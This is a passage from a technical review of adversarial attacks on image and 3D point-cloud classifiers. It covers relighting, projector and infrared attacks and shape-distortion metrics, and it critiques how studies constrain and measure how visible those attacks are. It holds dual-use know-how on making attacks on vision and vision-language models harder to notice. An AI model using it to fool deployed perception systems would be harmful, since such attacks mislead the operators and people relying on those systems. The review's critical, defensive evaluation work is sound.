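The constant pattern has the value $1/\sqrt{4\pi}$, or 0.282, in every direction, so raising its coefficient by 0.1 adds 0.028 to the light everywhere. If the original light has a brightness of 1 from all sides, this is a 2.8% increase.

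Changing all 49 coefficients at once allows much more. In any direction, the squares of the 49 patterns add up to $49/4\pi$, which puts an upper bound on the change:

$$0.1\sum_{k=1}^{49}|Y_k(\omega)| \;\le\; 0.1\,\sqrt{49}\,\sqrt{\frac{49}{4\pi}} \approx 1.38$$

No direction quite reaches this bound, because all 49 patterns would need to have the same size there. The lighting can change by about 1.2 in some directions 60 degrees from the vertical axis of the coordinates, but by only 0.49 along the axis. The same limit allows more than twice as much change in some directions as in others, just because of where the axes point. An L2 limit on the whole list would avoid this, since it allows the same maximum change in every direction.

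A matt surface hides most of this freedom. Each patch of it gathers light from the whole half of the sphere that it faces, so small bright and dark areas average out. Multiplying the light by the cosine from the first section and adding up over that half gives the share of each order that reaches the shading, relative to the constant pattern:

| Order | Number of patterns | Share that reaches the shading (ignoring sign) |
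|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 3 | 67% |
| 2 | 5 | 25% |
| 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 4.2% |
| 5 | 11 | 0 |
| 6 | 13 | 1.6% |

Eighteen of the 49 coefficients have no effect at all on a matt object, and another 22 have very little. Suppose an even light of brightness 1 gives a white matt surface a pixel value of 1. The largest possible change in its shading is then

$$0.028 \times \left(1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 3 + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 5 + \tfrac{1}{24}\cdot 9 + \tfrac{1}{64}\cdot 13\right) \approx 0.136$$

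The light from one direction can change by 1.2 while no pixel changes by more than 0.136, or about 35 grey steps. Changing only the constant coefficient changes pixels by seven steps, just under the common limit of eight. On a chrome kettle, changes to the higher-order coefficients would appear as bright and dark patches in the reflections, so a limit that suits a plaster bust may be far too loose for a kettle.

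The same limit also allows a larger relative change in brightness when the original light is dimmer. If the even light has a brightness of 0.2 instead of 1, the same change to the constant coefficient makes it 14% brighter. The limit also doesn't separate changes in colour from changes in brightness. An attacker can tint the light by raising a red coefficient and lowering the matching blue one by the same amount, and the L∞ size is the same as if both had been raised.

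### Light below zero

Suppose the original light has a brightness of 0.5 from every direction. Within the limit of 0.1, an attacker can reduce the light from some directions by 1.2, which leaves it at −0.7. No lamp can produce that. The renderer gives no warning, because a white matt surface changes by at most 0.136 and all its pixels stay above zero. A valid constraint set therefore needs a second condition alongside the limit on the coefficients:

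$$u(\omega) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every direction } \omega$$

A program can check for negative brightness at a few thousand directions spread over the sphere, but this check also rejects some valid descriptions of real light. If 49 coefficients describe a single small lamp, the brightness they give dips to about −13% of its peak some 46 degrees away from the lamp, because smooth patterns cannot add up to a sharp spot without overshooting around it. A safer method is to have the attack adjust the brightness of actual lamps, none of them below zero, and compute the coefficients from those.

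Liu and colleagues argue that spherical harmonics act as an implicit constraint against unrealistic lighting, because slowly varying patterns dominate natural light. They cite a finding that the first few orders reproduce the look of matt objects to within 1%. That finding justifies leaving out the higher orders when rendering, but it does not show that every combination of the lower orders is physically possible.

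### Three lamps in a photograph

Most photographs come without a mesh or a list of light sources. The Illumination Transformation Attack, from Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, gets round this by placing imaginary lamps on the picture itself. Each lamp has a centre $(x_i, y_i)$, a brightness $I_i$ and a spread $r_i$. Its light fades with distance from the centre, following a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve, and the contributions add up:

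$$F(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{3} I_i \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z-(x_i,y_i)\|^2}{2r_i^2}\right)$$

IC-Light, a generative model trained to relight photographs, then redraws the picture to match. The lamps have no depth, so how plausible the shading looks depends on what IC-Light has learned about light rather than on a calculation from the scene.

The attack keeps each lighting parameter within a fixed range by computing it as $A\tanh(q)+B$, where $q$ can be any number. Since $\tanh$ always lies between −1 and 1, the parameter stays between $B-A$ and $B+A$. Brightness ranges from 0.5 to 1.0, so $A$ is 0.25 and $B$ is 0.75. The spread ranges from 10 to 50, and the centre can be anywhere in the picture.

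Unlike a norm-ball, these ranges exclude the original lighting, because the lowest brightness is 0.5 and even the gentlest setting adds three lamps. The ranges also limit each lamp but not their combined brightness. An additional penalty discourages lamps closer than 50 apart, but three lamps exactly 50 apart, each with a brightness of 1 and a spread of 50, avoid it and together reach a brightness of 2.5 at the point equidistant from all three.

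A second penalty, with a weight of 0.1, uses LPIPS to keep the relit picture similar to the original and to prevent over- and underexposure. It is the only part of the method that measures how much the picture changed, and it does not cap that change. The printed formula mistakenly adds both penalties to a term that the attack should maximise, which would reward visible changes and crowded lamps. The code presumably subtracts them. Liu, Ruan and colleagues chose the weights by looking at examples and do not report how much the LPIPS penalty reduced the change.

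The search needs no gradients. It draws 20 sets of lamps, relights the photograph with each, moves towards the sets that worked best, and repeats this up to 200 times. The search was run on 300 photographs against four versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, scored the naturalness of the results on a four-point scale and gave the untouched photographs an average of 3.65.

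| Model | Accuracy, untouched | Accuracy, random lamps | Accuracy, optimised lamps | Naturalness, random / optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 71% | 46% | 2.56 / 2.11 |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 81% | 64% | 2.24 / 2.15 |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 93% | 84% | 2.48 / 2.17 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 67% | 51% | 2.33 / 2.15 |

The pictures also lowered the accuracy of models that answer questions about images, from 64% to 43% for LLaVA-1.6 and from 45% to 19% for OpenFlamingo.

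The scores don't support Liu, Ruan and colleagues' description of the naturalness as high. Optimised lamps lowered the score by about 1.5 points. On three of the four models they scored slightly better than two earlier attacks, one using shadows and one using natural light. On the fourth, OpenCLIP, they tied with the shadows and scored below the natural light. Random lamps alone caused 71% to 94% of the loss, so the pictures look less natural mainly because of the permitted ranges or IC-Light itself, and the search for errors adds little to the loss. Relighting the photographs with a neutral setting would have shown how much IC-Light contributes.

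The scores are also weak evidence of whether people would notice the changes, because GPT-4o rated the images and no human participants did. GPT-4o judged visual naturalness, physical consistency and the likelihood that the image was adversarial, and a combined score can't show which of the three caused a poor score.

### Ranges from data and suggestions from a language model

Instead of choosing a range by hand, an attacker can take it from examples. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space*, do this to protect portraits from software that puts one person's face on another's body. Their method, AIR, relights a portrait with nine spherical harmonic coefficients and adds pixel noise of up to 0.02. They fix the first two coefficients to avoid poor illumination. For each of the other seven, they compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation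 $\sigma$ in training data, and apply a penalty when the coefficient $V$ leaves its usual range:

$$p(V) = 1 - e^{-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{V-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^2}$$

The penalty levels off quickly. It is 0.86 at two standard deviations from the mean and 0.989 at three, and it can never exceed 1. Moving a coefficient from three standard deviations to ten adds only about 0.01 to the penalty. The formula therefore discourages unusual lighting, but the penalty is nearly the same for unusual and absurd values. It also treats the seven coefficients separately, although seven ordinary values can make an odd combination.

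Increasing the penalty's weight tenfold lowered the attack's success rate against one face-swapping model from 80% to 67%, so the attack still often succeeds under more ordinary light. Relighting alone succeeded 54% of the time, and noise alone 44%.

Lyu and colleagues say they consider differences in illumination acceptable. They asked 72 people to rate artefacts from 1 to 5, and 34.5% of the ratings for AIR were 4 or 5, compared with 7.4% for untouched portraits. They conclude that people generally accept changes in illumination. But the AIR portraits also contained noise, so the ratings can't isolate what people thought of the lighting.

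Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Light as Deception*, use a language model to keep the lighting plausible. Given a photograph, ChatGPT suggests two colours and a direction for the light. A program turns these into a smooth colour gradient, which IC-Light uses to relight the photograph. The method avoids IC-Light's usual modes, which follow a text instruction or a background photograph, because those also change what the background shows. The attack then adjusts the colours, and finally the gradient image itself. An extra term in the attack's objective rewards relit pictures that are similar to the original, as measured by CLIP, but there is no hard limit on the change.

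The second stage, which adjusts the gradient image, undermines the argument for plausibility because the light no longer has to be a smooth mix of two colours. Adjusting the colours alone lowered one model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human captions, from 0.757 to 0.692. Adjusting the gradient image alone lowered it to 0.612, and adjusting both lowered it to 0.605, so most of the effect came from the second stage. Starting from random colours instead of ChatGPT's suggestions made little difference, giving a score of 0.609.

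Yang and colleagues measured naturalness with NIQE, which scores a picture without comparing it with an original and gives more natural pictures lower scores. For two of the three captioning models, the attacked pictures scored better than the untouched photographs (8.65 against 9.53, for example). For the third, they scored much worse (9.78 against 5.79). Because NIQE can rate a relit photograph as more natural than the real one, it does not measure how visible the change is, and it is doubtful evidence of plausibility too.

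### Projectors, shadows and infrared

A projector can put a different colour on every small patch of an object, so a few lighting parameters cannot describe the attack. Researchers therefore return to comparing pictures, usually with the colour-difference formula CIEDE2000. It converts two colours into a single number, $\Delta E$, meant to reflect how different they look.

*CAPAA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sets thresholds of 2 to 5 for $\Delta E$. The attack strengthens the projected pattern until it fools the classifiers with high confidence and reaches the threshold. It then weakens the pattern and keeps the least visible version that still worked. *VIPA* (Han, Deng and Huang, 2026) uses a similar procedure and optimises the pattern for 18 camera positions at once. Its thresholds apply to an L2 distance, so they are not on the same scale as those in *CAPAA*.

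| Attack | Threshold | Measured $\Delta E$ | Success, any wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 2 | 2.10 | 75% |
| | 3 | 2.82 | 82% |
| | 4 | 3.46 | 85% |
| | 5 | 3.83 | 87% |
| *VIPA* | 4 | 1.58 | 71% |
| | 5 | 1.58 | 76% |
| | 6 | 1.59 | 77% |

Neither threshold strictly limits the measured difference. At a threshold of 2, the camera measured 2.10 on average, and in a further test with a teddy bear it measured 3.75. The attack checks the threshold in a simulation of the projector and camera, which may not match the real scene. In *VIPA*, raising the threshold by half barely changed the measured difference, so something else evidently determined its size. Li and colleagues also report a more useful figure, which counts an attack as successful only if it fools the classifier and the measured $\Delta E$ stays below a stated value.

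The measured $\Delta E$ also depends on the room. When Han, Deng and Huang ran the *CAPAA* attack on their own objects, it gave a $\Delta E$ of 1.64 at every threshold, about half of what Li and colleagues had measured at a threshold of 4. A single value for a whole picture also doesn't show where the change is. If that value is an average over pixels, a patch that covers 4% of the picture and has a $\Delta E$ of 50 adds only 2 to it.

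Both papers measure the change from a scene that the projector already lights with plain grey. This helps the attacker in practice, because a projector can't emit negative light but can darken a patch by dimming the grey. However, a passer-by may notice that a projector is shining on a teddy bear at all. This isn't captured by $\Delta E$, which only compares the pattern with the grey light. Neither paper tested its projections with participants.

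A shadow can only remove light from the source it blocks, which limits how dark it can be. If the sun supplies 80% of the light on a road sign and the rest of the sky supplies 20%, blocking the sun can't make the sign darker than a fifth of its sunlit brightness. An attacker can choose the shadow's outline, but its darkness depends largely on the weather.

In *When Lighting Deceives*, a shadow attack included for comparison lowered accuracy by 3 to 16 points. GPT-4o scored its pictures between 1.78 and 2.11, usually the lowest of the attacks tested. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which attacks road signs with patches along their edges, scores a shadow attack with GMSD, a measure of how much edge strength differs between two pictures. The shadow attack averaged 0.253, slightly better than pixel noise at 0.280 and worse than the paper's own patches at 0.236. But a real lamp post's shadow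 also adds strong edges to a sign, and people wouldn't find it suspicious.

An attacker can also use light that people can't see. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) attacks road-sign classifiers with near-infrared light, which many cameras record, and reports high success rates with 12 models at distances of up to 20 metres. A colour difference computed from the camera's picture would be large here, although a person at the scene wouldn't see the light. The *CAPAA* and *VIPA* scores also come from camera pictures, so they too measure what the camera records, not what a person sees. Kühr and colleagues describe projected patterns as perceptible to people.

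### Staying close or staying plausible

Some of these restrictions keep the new light close to the original, while others keep it within what might occur anyway.

| Attack | Quantity restricted | Type of restriction | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, coefficients | 147 lighting coefficients | Hard limit of 0.1 | Original light |
| Liu and colleagues, sky | Cloudiness and sun position | Form of the sky model | Possible skies |
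| Liu, Ruan and colleagues | Three lamps | Hard ranges | Ranges chosen by hand |
| | LPIPS | Penalty | Original photograph |
| Lyu and colleagues | Seven lighting coefficients | Penalty outside the usual range | Lighting in training data |
| Yang and colleagues | Similarity according to CLIP | Penalty | Original photograph |
| Li and colleagues | $\Delta E$ | Target in simulation | Scene under grey projector light |

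Each approach can allow attacks that the other rules out. Changing the light from noon to early evening alters nearly every pixel greatly, so it would fail any strict limit on colour difference, but the sky model permits it. A faint speckled pattern on a plain wall might pass the colour limit, though no sun or ceiling lamp would cast it. Liu, Ruan and colleagues combine their ranges with an LPIPS penalty, which can work against the purpose of the ranges because the penalty discourages large changes even when the new light is ordinary.

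Whether lighting is plausible also depends on the place. The sky model allows the sun at any height and in any direction, but a midday sun in the north would be wrong in London and normal in Sydney. Someone who knows the site would need to set narrower ranges. If the time and place were fixed, the attacker could change only the cloudiness.

If lighting parameters are limited to plausible ranges, a model that fails within them will sometimes also fail without an attacker, because such lighting occurs anyway. In the experiment with three lamps, random positions and brightnesses alone cut OpenCLIP's accuracy from 97% to 71%. If those ranges had described real rooms, the operator would have faced this drop without any attack, whether or not anyone noticed the lamps.

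## When the measures disagree about which attack is less visible

Each measure of shape change misses something that another catches, so many attacks on shape penalise several at once. They minimise a weighted sum:

$$L_{\text{fool}} + \beta\,(\lambda_1 D_1 + \lambda_2 D_2 + \dots)$$

The first term falls as the classifier gets closer to a wrong answer. Each $D$ is a measure of change, each $\lambda$ sets that measure's share of the penalty, and $\beta$ sets how much the whole penalty matters relative to fooling the classifier. Researchers have to choose these weights, and their choices influence which kind of change the attack makes.

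### Choosing the weights

Researchers usually set the inner weights by hand. *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives Chamfer distance a weight of 1,000, Hausdorff distance 100 and L2 distance 0.1. At the attack's average scores against PointNet, the three weighted terms come to about 0.08, 0.72 and 0.02. Chamfer distance has the largest weight, but its values are so small that Hausdorff distance makes up nearly 90% of the penalty.

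Many attacks follow Carlini and Wagner and choose $\beta$ by binary search for each object. If the attack fools the classifier, the program raises $\beta$ to get a smaller change, and if it fails, the program lowers $\beta$. After about ten rounds, the program keeps the best successful result. For HiT-ADV, Lou and colleagues start $\beta$ at 10 and search between 0 and 80. They count an attack as a failure only if the classifier is still right when $\beta$ reaches zero and the penalty no longer restrains the change.

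*Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* describes a penalty as equivalent to a fixed limit on distance. For a single object, a given $\beta$ may lead to the same result as some limit, but that limit differs between objects. An easily misclassified vase may need a change of 0.02 and a chair that is harder to misclassify may need 0.2, and both count as successes.

### One attack with four objectives

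Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Eidos*, tested how much the choice of measure matters. They attacked PointNet with 1,000 objects, using the same algorithm and step size, and changed only the measure that the attack minimised. All four versions succeeded every time. The paper's Chamfer and Hausdorff distances are one-way and squared, and its curvature term comes from GeoA3.

| Measure minimised | L2 | Chamfer (× 0.0001) | Hausdorff (× 0.01) | Curvature change (× 0.01) |
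|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.071 | 0.61 | 1.41 | 0.12 |
| Chamfer | 0.507 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| Hausdorff | 0.576 | 1.58 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Curvature | 0.726 | 3.47 | 5.07 | 0.20 |

Three of the four versions had the best score on the measure they minimised. The exception was the version that minimised curvature change. The L2 version changed curvature least, so the search for low curvature change evidently stopped well short of the best solution. Reporting only Hausdorff distance would show a fivefold improvement for the Hausdorff version over the L2 version, but its changes were eight times as large by L2 distance and altered curvature almost three times as much.

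Eidos doesn't need $\beta$. It steps towards a wrong answer until the classifier gives one, then steps to reduce the measure, leaving out the part of each step that would directly undo the error. With several measures, it reduces them in turn, along directions at right angles to one another.

No combination of measures was best on everything. Minimising Hausdorff distance and curvature change together gave a Hausdorff distance of 0.99 and a curvature change of 0.17, in the units of the table. Pairing Hausdorff distance with L2 instead reduced it to 0.52, and pairing curvature change with L2 reduced it to 0.09. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Hausdorff distance and curvature are hard to reduce together. The altered spheres suggest that this is because small random movements keep the Hausdorff distance low but roughen the surface, while a broad dent keeps the surface smooth but raises the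 Hausdorff distance.

Of the results that fool the classifier, Eidos keeps the one with the lowest unweighted sum of the measures. This favours measures with larger values. When the attack minimised all four measures, L2 averaged 0.337 and the other three together less than 0.01, so L2 made up about 98% of the sum. This may partly explain why including L2 seemed to help with every other measure.

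### Topo-ADV and the score for even spacing

Topo-ADV, which Nampoothiry and colleagues published in April 2026, tries to change an object's topology, meaning its separate pieces, loops and enclosed cavities. For a point cloud, the attack joins points within a gradually increasing distance of each other and records when each loop or cavity appears and when it fills in. The objective uses the same weights for every object: 10 for fooling the classifier, 0.001 for topology, and 5 for the sum of Chamfer distance and changes in normals, curvature and Laplacian smoothness.

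Without the topology and geometry terms, the success rate against PointNet fell only from 99.86% to 99.19%. The paper gives no distances for that run, so it doesn't show whether the geometry terms made the changes smaller.

The main comparison uses two scores that Lou and colleagues used for HiT-ADV. Curvature deviation measures changes in the local variation in bending, and uniformity measures how evenly the points are spread. Lower is better for both.

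| ModelNet40 | Uniformity, PointNet | Curvature deviation, PointNet | Uniformity, DGCNN | Curvature deviation, DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topo-ADV | 0.0121 | 1.2328 | 0.0137 | 2.8549 |
| HiT-ADV | 0.2883 | 0.4709 | 0.2867 | 0.1946 |

Topo-ADV is better by a factor of more than 20 on uniformity and worse by a factor of almost 15 on curvature deviation against DGCNN. Its curvature score is the second highest against DGCNN and the highest on another collection of objects, ShapeNet Part. Nampoothiry and colleagues describe the score as comparable to those of strong rivals and the third lowest of eleven, which is true for PointNet.

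HiT-ADV is less visible by the curvature score, which measures the same quantity the attack is designed around, but the attacks' settings suggest that Topo-ADV is less visible. Both attacks try to make the classifier's raw score for a wrong answer exceed its score for the right one by a set margin, which is 30 for HiT-ADV but only 0.05 for Topo-ADV. Lou and colleagues found that a larger margin makes the changes less subtle.

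Topo-ADV doesn't optimise uniformity, so its low score would be better evidence if the two figures were comparable. They probably aren't. *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* gives a version of the formula. It computes two numbers for each point $i$, multiplies them together and averages the products over the cloud:

$$A_i = \frac{(m_i-M)^2}{M} \qquad B_i = \frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{j}\frac{(d_{ij}-h_i)^2}{h_i}$$

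Here $m_i$ is the number of points in a small ball around point $i$, and $M$ is the number expected if the points were spread evenly. The distance from each of those points to its nearest neighbour in the ball is $d_{ij}$, and $h_i$ is the spacing they would have in a regular hexagonal pattern.

The formula doesn't include the original object, so an evenly sampled teapot would score well as an altered aeroplane. An unaltered cloud of randomly sampled points also doesn't score zero. The ten attacks compared with Topo-ADV on PointNet all score between 0.29 and 0.38, although they change the points in very different ways, so most of that score seems to come from how the original points were spread. Topo-ADV would have to rearrange almost the whole cloud to lower the score to 0.0121.

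A difference in settings is a more likely explanation. The score depends on the radius of the small balls, and neither paper reports its radius. For the unaltered sphere with 1,024 random points, doubling this radius from 0.1 to 0.2 roughly quadruples the average of $A_i$. The scores for the competing attacks match those of Lou and colleagues to the last digit, so Nampoothiry and colleagues evidently copied them and computed only the score for their own attack. They also left out the third measure in the original table, the distance from each point to its nearest neighbours.

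Nampoothiry and colleagues argue that evenly spaced points make a cloud look plausible because people are sensitive to irregular density. They cite no evidence for this and report no study with participants.

### A Chamfer distance 130 times lower

A second comparison sets Topo-ADV against critical feature guidance, an attack that damages the features that different classifiers have in common.

| | Chamfer | Hausdorff | L2 |
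|---|---|---|---|
| Critical feature guidance | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Topo-ADV | 0.0024 | 0.23 | 0.54 |

Nampoothiry and colleagues conclude that Topo-ADV keeps the surface much closer to the original despite a "moderately higher" L2 distance. They took the figures in the first row from *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance*, which gives no formulas or units for them and doesn't state which of its two limits, 0.18 or 0.45, they correspond to.

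The three figures in that row can't all be ordinary distances for the same clouds. An altered point is never further from the original cloud than from its own old position, and no single point can move further than the L2 distance for the whole cloud. The Hausdorff distance therefore can't exceed the L2 distance, but the row gives 0.36 for Hausdorff and 0.22 for L2. With 1,024 points, an L2 distance of 0.22 also means the points moved at most 0.007 on average, so even a two-way Chamfer distance can't exceed 0.014.

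The 0.22 may be the average movement per point, under the looser limit. On that scale Topo-ADV's figure would be at most 0.017, and it would score better on all three measures. Alternatively, the paper may have multiplied its Chamfer and Hausdorff distances by 100, as many tables do. Topo-ADV's Chamfer distance would then be only slightly lower (0.0024 against 0.0032), and its Hausdorff distance would be over 60 times as large. Without the units, the comparison can't show which attack changed the objects less.

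The attacks also have different goals. Critical feature guidance is meant to fool classifiers the attacker has never had access to. With a limit of 0.18, its examples made for PointNet fooled DGCNN 39% of the time, compared with 23% for Topo-ADV. Nampoothiry and colleagues also test this, but leave critical feature guidance out of that comparison.

### What a limit of 0.55 allows

Topo-ADV also has a hard limit on movement. After each step, it removes the part of every movement along the original normal, then shortens any movement longer than 0.55. Nampoothiry and colleagues say this keeps the surface smooth and prevents excessive movement.

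If the object fits in a ball of radius 1, as is usual, 0.55 is more than a quarter of its greatest possible width. The tangent plane touches a curved surface at only one point, so a point that moves far along the plane leaves the surface. On the unit sphere, a point that moves 0.55 ends $\sqrt{1+0.55^2} \approx 1.14$ from the centre, which is 0.14 off the surface. On a round chair leg with a radius of 0.02, a point that moves 0.55 sideways ends 0.53 from the leg. A point at the edge of a flat table top can slide 0.55 past the edge without leaving the plane.

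Nampoothiry and colleagues say they took the limit from HiT-ADV, but the settings Lou and colleagues list include penalties and no limit per point. The limit seems to matter little in practice. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.0 increased the success rate from 99.86% to 99.95% and left both visibility scores almost unchanged. This suggests that something else stops most points well short of 0.55, and that the limit is a poor guide to how far they move.

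If all 1,024 points moved equally far, the reported L2 distance of 0.54 would mean that each moved 0.017, and the two-way Chamfer distance would be about 0.03. The paper reports a Chamfer distance of 0.0024, so most points must have moved much less and a few much more. Moving five or six points by 0.23 and the rest hardly at all would roughly fit all three figures. These are averages over many objects, but they suggest something closer to the sphere with a spike than to a cloud "geometrically indistinguishable" from the original, which is how the paper describes its results.

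### Comparisons at equal success

Several studies make attacks easier to compare by tuning each one to its highest success rate before measuring the changes. Tang, Du and colleagues did this with ten attacks in *Imperceptible 3D Point Cloud Attacks on Lattice-based Barycentric Coordinates* (2025), and all ten reached 100% success. They divide the space around an object into small tetrahedra and penalise changes in each point's position relative to the corners of its tetrahedron.

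Adding this penalty to a simple gradient attack on PointNet gave the lowest Chamfer distance, L2 distance and curvature change of the ten. An earlier method that maps the whole object onto a sphere had the lowest Hausdorff distance (0.0021 against 0.0036). Combined with a different attack, that method had the third-lowest Hausdorff distance but the second-highest curvature change. So the measures still disagree when every attack succeeds equally often.

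Chen and colleagues also compared attacks at nearly equal success rates. HiT-ADV had the lowest curvature deviation in the paper that introduced it, but here it had the highest Chamfer distance of the ten attacks on PointNet, at 0.0045. SI-Adv, which slides points along the surface, had a distance of 0.00037. Chen and colleagues judged from pictures that HiT-ADV produces few stray points but visibly deforms the object. Its high Chamfer distance doesn't by itself show that the change is noticeable, because a smooth shift of a large region raises that distance even when it looks natural.

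Their own attack, SubAttack, had the lowest Chamfer and L2 distances in that test. It chooses which points to move partly by the three distances in the comparison, which would normally be a serious objection, but most of its improvement doesn't come from optimising those measures. They also tested a simpler version that doesn't use those distances and only adjusts the step for each point and object, and it scored almost as well, with a Chamfer distance of 0.00009 against 0.00008.

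*Less Is More* (2025) also compares attacks by the number of points they alter. Its sparse attack reached its highest success rate while altering far fewer points than attacks that move nearly the whole cloud, and it also scored lower on most distance measures.

All of these comparisons hold success constant and let the distances vary, so they can't show how often each attack would succeed if, say, no point could end up further than 0.05 from the original surface. An attack that keeps changing the object after fooling the classifier may also end up with larger distances than it needed.

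### What a fair comparison would report

*Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* (2023) criticizes the use of different datasets, limits and measures across studies. Running every attack again on the same objects and the same trained classifier would remove much of the problem. Figures copied from different papers may not be comparable even when the attack, classifier and measure have the same names. GeoA3's average L2 distance on PointNet, for example, is 1.31 in the lattice study, 1.36 in the study by Chen and colleagues and 4.49 in *Eidos*.

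The report should give the formula for each measure, the scale of the objects and the number of points, and state which measures each attack optimised. It should include at least one measure that none of the attacks optimised. For scores such as uniformity, which are calculated without comparison to the original object, it should also give the original's score.

Averages can mislead when attacks fail on different objects. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on 50 of 100 objects, each with a Hausdorff distance of 0.05. Another makes the same changes to those 50 and also succeeds on the rest, each with a distance of 0.15. Its average is 0.10, so it looks twice as visible, even though the two attacks changed the first 50 objects identically. This may have affected a test in *Eidos* with a defence that removes stray points and fills in new ones. Eidos had lower average distances than SI-Adv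 but succeeded on 77% of objects, compared with 91% for SI-Adv, and Zhang and colleagues say that it failed on those that needed large changes.

Instead, they recommend a curve that shows, for every possible limit on the size of the change, the share of objects for which the attack succeeds with a smaller change. In the example, the two curves would be identical up to a distance of 0.15, where the second would rise from 50% to 100%. However, their printed formula divides by the number of successes, so both curves would end at 100%. It should divide by the total number of attacked objects.

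Each measure should have its own curve. If one attack's curve is at least as high as its rival's on every measure and at every limit, it is reasonable to call that attack the smaller change. If the curves cross, or the measures favour different attacks, adding the scores together hides the disagreement, because the total depends on another set of weights. Deciding which change is less visible then requires evidence about what people notice.

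## What vision experiments say people notice

Much of the evidence about which changes people notice comes from outside adversarial research. Engineers who compress 3D models round off vertex positions to save space, and those who watermark models hide an ownership code in the surface. Both want the result to look like the original, so they have asked people to rate distorted meshes. Researchers who study photo editing have asked how far the light on one object can differ from the light around it before people notice.

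### Ratings of distorted meshes

*Perceptual Metrics for Static and Dynamic Triangle Meshes* (Corsini, Larabi and colleagues, 2013) surveys the work on meshes and describes the usual procedure. Researchers distort a few original objects in several ways, ask observers to score each result, and average the scores. They then check whether a formula ranks the meshes in the same order as the observers. Four collections of these ratings are public.

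| Collection | Meshes | Distortion | Observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 88, from 4 objects | Noise or smoothing, everywhere or only in rough, smooth or intermediate areas | 12 |
| Masking | 26, from 4 objects | Noise in rough or smooth areas | 11 |
| Simplification | 30, from 5 objects | Fewer triangles | 65 |
| Compression | 68, from 5 objects | Compression errors | 69 |

In the general-purpose collection, observers scored each mesh from 0 (identical to the original) to 10 (worst). In the compression collection, they saw the original with two distorted versions and chose the better of the two.

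The next table gives the Spearman correlation between each measure and the observers' judgements. A correlation of 1 means both give the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Measure | General-purpose | Masking | Simplification | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausdorff distance | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Root mean square distance | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Distance and Laplacian, equal weights | 0.33 | 0.42 | – | 0.67 |
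| Distance and Laplacian, more weight on Laplacian | 0.39 | 0.40 | – | 0.74 |
| Stretching of triangles | 0.16 | 0.39 | – | 0.57 |
| Change in total roughness (3DWPM1) | 0.69 | 0.29 | – | 0.82 |
| Angles between triangles (DAME) | 0.77 | 0.68 | – | 0.86 |
| Roughness adjusted for masking (FMPD) | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Curvature at several scales (MSDM2) | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

The compression figures are averages of separate correlations for each object, which is an easier test than ranking different objects together.

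The table omits Chamfer distance but includes root mean square distance, which is similar. In the simplification collection, the latter uses distances from each surface to the nearest part of the other, much as a two-way squared Chamfer distance does. Its correlation of 0.64 there is respectable, but that collection contains only one kind of distortion, spread evenly over each object.

Hausdorff distance has the lowest correlation in all four collections. When noise covers a whole surface, the largest movement of any one point is a poor guide to how the object looks. None of the collections was built around isolated stray points, so these results don't refute the earlier argument that Hausdorff distance is good at catching a single spike.

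The measure of stretching adds up how much each triangle deforms within its own plane. It is relevant to the $\epsilon$-isometric attack and to penalties on edge length, which assume that a shape looks the same if lengths on its surface hardly change. The measure's low correlations suggest that people pay little attention to stretching, at least when the object has no pattern on it.

### Comparing one object with another

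*A Multiscale Metric for 3D Mesh Visual Quality Assessment* (Lavoué, 2011) reports the correlations for each object. In the general-purpose collection, root mean square distance ranks the distorted versions of a bust of Venus almost as people do, with a correlation of 0.90, but the correlation for a model called Dyno is only 0.003. In the simplification collection, the correlation is 0.94 for three of the five objects but 0.43 for a head, though each of these figures is based on only six versions.

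A distance can therefore be a fair guide when the object and the kind of distortion stay the same. But attack papers usually average Chamfer distance over dozens of categories and compare attacks that deform objects in different ways, where distance did worst.

Lavoué shows five altered versions of a horse model, all at the same root mean square distance from the original. One has a watermark made of gentle bumps and looks nearly identical to the original, while another has random noise and looks very poor. Corsini and colleagues compare two watermarked busts of Venus. The one with the larger distance (0.0017 against 0.0009) looks better because its surface bends gradually.

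### How the better measures work

MSDM2, which Lavoué designed, compares curvature in small neighbourhoods. For each vertex of the altered mesh, it finds the nearest point on the original surface. It then calculates the mean curvature, the average of the surface's two main bends, throughout a small ball around each. The first of three comparisons uses the averages:

$$L = \frac{|\mu-\hat\mu|}{\max(\mu,\hat\mu)+K}$$

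Here $\mu$ is the average curvature around the altered vertex, $\hat\mu$ is the average around its match, and $K$ is a constant that prevents division by zero. The same change in curvature gives a smaller value where the surface already bends sharply. If $K$ is small, a rise from 1 to 2 gives 0.5, but a rise from 10 to 11 gives only 0.09.

The second comparison does the same with the standard deviation of the curvature, and the third checks whether high and low curvature fall in the same places. The third counts half as much as each of the others. Lavoué repeats the calculation for balls with radii of 1%, 1.5% and 2% of the object's longest side, averages the results, and combines the vertices' scores $d_i$ as

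$$\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^3\Big)^{1/3}$$

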